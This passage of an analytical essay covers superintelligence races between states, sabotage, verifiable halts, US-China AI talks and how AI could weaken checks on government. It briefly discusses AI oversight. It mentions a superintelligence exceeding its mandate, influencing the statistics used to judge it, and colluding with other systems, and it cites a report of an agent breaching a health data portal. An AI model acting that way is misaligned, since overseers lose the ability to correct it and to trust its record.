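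The idea is attractive because the threat of sabotage could restrain a government that isn't afraid of AI. At a p of 5%, racing alone is worth 4.5. If successful sabotage would leave the racing state with a loss of 10 instead, racing stops being worthwhile once sabotage has more than a 31% chance of success. This assumes that the saboteur can attack in time and suffers no retaliation, and critics doubt both assumptions.

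Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that planes and missiles are much easier to count than AI is to measure. Governments may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the race. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop a project, and cite sceptics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote in 2025 that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". Covert attacks are also a poor threat, because a government that blames a failed training run on bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, since it hides the saboteur.

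Escalation is the more serious worry. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they think either might risk such a war if it saw an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat of war would then be least credible early on, when there was time for inspections and talks, and most credible when leaders had very little time to think.

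Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer, so he helps run the kind of project that such a policy would threaten. On 22 November 2026 he wrote, "We should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI," according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

### Is there a race at all?

The "triple risk" in Rendall and colleagues' title is that a state that races may lose, provoke a war, or help create machines that nobody controls. The two-state model includes the risks of losing and of uncontrolled machines but leaves out war, so it makes racing look better than it is.

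They also answer Aschenbrenner's argument for racing, that the leader could use part of its lead to make the machines safe. In the model's terms, p would be lower if the more careful side were far ahead. They reply that this plan requires China to let the United States win without attacking first, and then to accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. It also requires a US government that wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of one. A lead only helps with safety if it is large and lasts, and spies could shorten it by stealing models.

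Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people linked to the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing. As they acknowledge, this evidence mostly concerns what China says and does in public. A secret project would look much the same from outside. Even if China is not racing, Washington's belief that it is can start a race just as easily. If Washington is certain that Beijing is racing, then under the model it should race at any p below 1, and Beijing then has to do the same.

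They recommend that states share research on how to keep AI under control, because no state gains if a rival loses control of its machines. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would lower p. If two states are already racing, cutting p from 20% to 5% improves their results from −20 to −5. But if they were holding back only because they put p at 20%, the same cut would make racing attractive again and could take them from 0 to −5. Safer AI could therefore weaken an agreement that depends on fear, though this is not a good reason to keep safety methods secret.

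### A halt that inspectors could check

Proposals for an international halt or limit range from the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause to Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates*. The 2025 draft treaty that cites America's "born secret" rule as a precedent is among the more detailed. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require owners to keep any cluster of more than about 16 advanced chips in a monitored facility. The chip limit supports the training limit, because 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need roughly five years to complete 10²⁴ operations at realistic speeds.

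A treaty's fixed limits would gradually become too generous as methods improved. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limits or restrict the research itself, which would be much harder to inspect.

States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a factory in Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspecting AI would be harder, because those missiles were too big to hide in a car, whereas someone can send a model out of a data centre over a cable.

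Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could carry out some inspections. The system would examine a facility's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility complied, so that no human inspector learned any secrets. The researchers call the idea speculative. Each government would also have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the AI system.

They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They think states would cheat without verification and the threat of force. This objection is strong if governments see little danger. If two governments put the danger, p, at 20%, neither wants to cheat on a partner that complies, and inspections that left each side 60% sure of the other's compliance would be enough. If they put p at 10%, the same inspections would not be enough.

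A halt would also preserve whatever lead exists when it begins. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan partly for that reason, and China could make the same complaint about a treaty that stopped development while American models were ahead.

### Countries that cannot win

Middle powers such as Britain, France and Australia have some influence abroad but little prospect of winning the race to build superhuman AI. They would suffer from a catastrophe, however low its probability, and would gain little from the race unless a victorious ally shared the benefits. Unless they expect that, they should prefer a halt. The effects of AI incidents already cross borders. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

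Some smaller countries could slow both superpowers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories make most of those chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory used with them. But all three depend on American protection and would find it much harder to act against the United States than against China. The Netherlands has mostly used its position to restrict sales to China at Washington's urging. The EU can set conditions for selling AI in its market, but a developer could build a superintelligence without selling it in Europe.

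Middle powers have been more active at the United Nations. The General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI in 2025, two years after the Secretary-General created a temporary advisory body, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. On 23 September 2026, France's foreign minister chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. Yoshua Bengio, the scientific panel's co-chair, told the council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also spoke. Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification, a system for reporting serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

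The governments disagreed about who should make the rules. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), France wanted an international framework, and Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency next year. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to develop their own expertise and share best practices. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them.

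### Washington and Beijing

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Officials from both sides had, however, discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. After Xi's visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments would also set up a channel for serious AI incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain which incidents would justify its use or what information each side would share.

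The two governments described the agreement differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of a dialogue channel "on AI" and said that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. The disagreement about the UN matters more than the name. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", in the words of Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China risks little by taking this position while the United States opposes a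 global regulator, so it isn't good evidence of what China would sign.

The incident channel could be useful, but only if each government learns of incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. Reporting to the US federal government is still mostly voluntary, so it might have nothing to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

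In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could matter more than the channel, because if both governments ran similar tests, they would have better grounds to agree on how dangerous AI is. Agreement matters because in the model one sceptical government is enough to start a race.

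Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead over China. The Chinese account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quotes Xi's more general wish to keep AI "under human control". Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The new agreement is broader, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contained it. Neither country could easily check whether a person in the other's armed forces had really made a decision.

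The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology "may be too super". He had long argued that regulation would help China catch up, so this was a change in what he said. But he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). None of the agreements so far limits what either country may build.

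Relations have worsened since. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that three US agencies warned companies about doing business in China, and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "malicious smearing". The presidents are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January, according to Sky News Arabia.

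## What state control would do to government itself

Most writers who expect governments to take charge of superintelligence assume that those governments would stay as they are, and Aschenbrenner's trust in constitutional government depends on this assumption. But a constitution restrains rulers only while other people can make them obey it, and machines that do nearly all mental work could leave those people with much less power.

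### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that liberty survives only between a state strong enough to crush society (the "despotic Leviathan") and one too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights (the "absent Leviathan"). A country stays between them only if state and society keep pace with each other, and new technology can upset the balance.

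*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that human-level AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A state could use it to watch every camera feed live and punish every minor offence. Many laws would become harsh if officials enforced them completely, because legislators expected some leniency. In 2022, for example, American regulators made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Many people drive that way and police usually let it pass, but software leaves a record of each violation.

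Private groups could also use AI against the state, to hide money, invent identities or organise an insurgency faster than officials could follow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) imagines a slow American government that loses its functions one by one. AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses turn to private arbitration, and by the 2040s many cities operate as company towns. This is speculation, and the best evidence for it is modest. In markets such as New York, ride-hailing apps cut taxis' share of trips from about 90% to 10% in five years, which moved much of the job of policing drivers from a public commission to companies. But New York limited the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018 and set minimum pay for their drivers, so a city can recover some of the control it loses.

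The corridor describes a balance, but it can't be used to predict which way a country will lose that balance. That depends largely on who gets the most capable machines. If the state takes control of them, despotism is the more likely danger.

### When orders no longer need people

In September 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters locked it in his safe and did not act on it. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed within days. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay series, argues more generally that leaders cannot have an economy or an army without people. Those people can refuse, delay or warn someone.

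Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 200 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The probability that it stays secret is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If machines replace all but ten of those people, the probability rises to 90%. The figures are invented, and real officials influence one another, but replacing people with machines would clearly make such orders easier to keep secret. Trump and Xi's understanding that a human should be involved in launching any major military operation would preserve only one person who could refuse, where there used to be thousands.

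The change would probably be gradual. US agencies listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in 2023, most of which produced data or supported a human decision. Bullock and colleagues expect human-level systems to do whole jobs as "artificial bureaucrats" while civil servants supervise them. They warn that a few people would end up making the decisions unless governments deliberately spread control.

Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, however. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the leadership imprisoned him and sent other units. Officials also obstruct lawful work. In one trial that Bullock and colleagues cite, a model correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently. Replacing such officials with AI would make both good and bad governments more effective.

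Machines could also refuse illegal orders if developers trained them to. A model trained this way would refuse in every office at once, and the threat of prison would not deter it. But whoever controlled the training could remove the refusals everywhere at once. A company that builds such refusals into its models also risks losing its military customers unless the full appeals court in Washington reverses the ruling against Anthropic.

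### When the state no longer needs taxpayers

Citizens also have power over a government because it depends on their work. Drago and Laine compare a state that depends on AI revenue to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or another resource rather than from taxing its people. Such a government gains little by educating its citizens or keeping them content. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists associate with oil.

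*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a similar process. According to the summary in *Position* (2026), it argues that governments respond to people because people drive the economy. As AI outcompetes people in one role after another, they lose influence over the state without anyone seizing power.

A tax strike would put less pressure on a state that got most of its revenue from machines. If people provide 80% of a state's revenue and a tenth of them stop paying, the state loses 8% of its income. If people provide only 10%, the same protest loses it 1%. A general strike would lose force in the same way.

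The oil comparison is weaker than these writers suggest. *Position* says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about the two Gulf monarchies. Those governments give citizens subsidies and public jobs but little say in national politics, so they better illustrate the risk that people may be comfortable but powerless. Norway stayed a democracy after growing rich from oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic.

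People can also have political influence without working. Retired people produce little for the market, yet politicians in rich democracies rarely dare to cut pensions, because retirees vote in large numbers. The more serious worry is whether elections would stay free if a government had little to fear from cancelling them. The disempowerment argument also depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they take uninterrupted technical progress for granted.

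*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax would replace lost income tax, but it would also make the state more dependent on machines, which is the source of the problem, so it matters who receives the money. Alaska pays part of its oil earnings directly to residents each year, and they object quickly when a politician tries to reduce the payment. A similar payment from a token tax would give citizens an interest to defend, though they would still need votes to do so. Drago and Laine would rather develop technologies that keep people economically useful. This would preserve citizens' bargaining power if it worked, but it becomes harder as machines approach superintelligence.

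### One project or several

A government that wanted to control superintelligence might combine its country's leading developers into one project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should do this, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does.

| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical staff report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. A protected channel handles dissent. |
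| Pauses | Any technical employee can briefly halt a training run. Longer halts need approval from more senior people. |
| Board | Civilian experts, with legal authority from Congress, can block the training or internal use of a model. |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that staff follow the rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe before each stage. |
| Crisis planning | A separate body tracks rival countries, so that the builders can't exaggerate a threat to justify haste. |
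| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries comply with a treaty. |
| Limits on automated research | The project caps how much AI may speed up its own development. A thirtyfold speed-up could need thirty times as many hours of human review. |

These measures mostly protect against accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse's study excludes the concentration of power, though she wants the project to prepare for a coup by some of its own members, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Those responses could stop a group of engineers, but a president who joined the plot would command the armed forces. The board could offer some protection if Congress modelled it, as she suggests, on the one that oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates that board's five members, but the Senate must confirm them and no party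 may hold more than three seats.

One possible advantage of centralisation is that a single project could set one list of dangers that require a pause, without the risk that a less careful competitor would carry on. But Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that centralisation would be a mistake because it would concentrate power. With several projects, no single leadership controls all the best models, outsiders can compare what different developers report, and employees who object can find similar work elsewhere.

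Events in 2026 partly support the case for several projects. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was an independent company with other customers, but its refusal had less effect because the Pentagon could turn to other companies' models. Government could get much of the benefit of centralisation by applying one set of pause rules to several developers, as long as it could enforce them. Neither this approach nor a single American project would stop foreign rivals from racing.

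### Overseers who cannot judge the machine

Even a well-designed board has to understand what it oversees. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. To test what happens without that assumption, he imagines a superintelligent machine with limited public authority, such as checking compliance with treaties. Elected governments keep all their other powers, people can override the machine, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. He also assumes that the machine tries to do its job.

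Rost tries out six tests on existing institutions, then applies them to the machine.

| Test | Question | Existing case | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and assess the reasons for decisions? | A secret formula that rates offenders' risk for judges in Wisconsin | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone demand explanations and impose penalties? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
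| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, appointed for at most six months | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest its power, even if it behaves well? | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' right to object to EU proposals | Fails, but better design might help |
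| Resilience | Can government still function if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

The machine fails the subsidiarity test because its role would tend to grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it had done the first ones well, or it might exceed its mandate in an emergency and get approval afterwards. Its role could also grow because many problems have no clear boundaries. Even if each extension were democratic, elected bodies could end up with little to decide.

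Rost's most useful finding is that several safeguards would fail together. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint her. Three independent checks that each catch 80% of abuses would together miss only 0.8% of them (0.2³). But if all three depend on the same overseers' understanding, and that understanding fails in 20% of cases, they would together miss 20%, and an extra committee would add almost no protection.

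One objection is that the result is circular, because Rost judges a machine that people can't understand by standards that require understanding. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, so he has not rigged them. This is a good answer for most tests but a weaker one for legitimacy, where the failure follows almost directly from his definitions. Legitimacy also depends on whether the machine's reasoning is hidden or beyond human minds. The Wisconsin formula was only hidden, since its makers could have published it. Rost accepts that this failure becomes a technical problem if researchers can learn to translate a superintelligence's reasoning into terms people can follow.

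People also trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, such as surgeons, by looking at their results. Rost thinks this is the most promising basis for giving a machine authority, but a superintelligence might influence the statistics people used to judge it. He suggests that several systems with different aims could check one another. They would have to avoid colluding, and people would still need a way to decide which was right when they disagreed. If officials can't decide, the machine may in effect govern, even if they own it and sign every decision.

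### Private, national and multilateral control

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note whose conclusions are "weakly held", examines who would rule if the first project to build human-level AI became a world government. This could happen if an intelligence explosion gave the project a decisive strategic advantage and its machines obeyed it. The project would then choose whether to hand power back.

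| | Private company | One government | Coalition of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop it | Its own government, by taking it over | Other states, by threatening war or withholding chip-making parts | Few others, since members would have more military power and perhaps the whole chip supply chain |
| Who would rule | The chief executive or the largest shareholders | The government in charge | Several governments that could oppose one another |
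| Main danger | Personal rule | That government becomes authoritarian | Excluded states steal the models or attack |

Forethought concludes that the prospect of a world government makes a coalition more attractive than a single government, and a single government more attractive than a company. Private control of superintelligence would therefore not keep power dispersed. Voters, who can remove a president, have no say over a chief executive, and a board designed to protect shareholders has never had to restrain someone with a ruler's power.

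But this ranking assumes that the project already dominates the world. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a company has a 5% chance of achieving dominance and, if it does, an 80% chance of producing a dictator. The total risk is 4%. A national project with a 20% chance of dominance and a 30% chance of then producing a dictator would carry a 6% risk, even though it is safer once it dominates. Forethought says it is not ranking the options overall. It also expects a government to take over a successful private project, probably in haste and without allies, so starting with a company may only delay national control.

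A coalition would need a constitution. Forethought suggests an interim one that members must renegotiate after some years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, because members could later use advanced AI to help design a better government. Large countries would get more votes than small ones, but each country's share would be fixed, since a country that could rapidly create digital citizens might otherwise outvote the rest. It would be hard to make the interim rulers give up power. Roman dictators usually resigned on time, but unlike them, rulers with advanced AI could be too powerful for anyone to remove.

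Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a worldwide body, partly because the US government would probably not accept a worldwide one. It also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a far larger gain than going from a hundred million to eight billion. That is true if gains are measured as multiples, but the second step adds almost eight billion people, who may not accept that measure. Forethought therefore wants the coalition to share the benefits widely and give outsiders credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty, though a coalition that no one could stop would struggle to make those assurances believable.

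### Whether institutions can adapt

Free governments have survived disruptive technology before. Bullock and colleagues note that industrialisation brought mass movements that threatened the established order, and democracies responded in the early twentieth century with social security and formal collective bargaining.

American institutions still constrain the executive in 2026, as the San Francisco judgment for Anthropic, the midterms and New York's AI law show. Federalism also makes it harder to seize power from within the federal government. Thousands of state and local offices run elections, so a president with obedient machines in every federal agency would still not control the people who count the votes.

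However, earlier reforms depended partly on power that AI may take away from ordinary people. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment gave people leverage over their rulers by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If people lose that leverage when machines replace them, they may not be able to force similar reforms afterward. They would have to secure them while governments still need their work.

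Legislatures could, for example, require that humans count votes and authorise arrests, give courts access to the records of government AI, and make official models refuse orders that a court has ruled unlawful. Bullock and colleagues likewise recommend offices in which people and machines share the work, along with technologies that protect privacy. These measures would make government slower and more expensive than full automation. Officials would face pressure to drop them in any crisis, or whenever a rival state seemed to benefit from doing without them.
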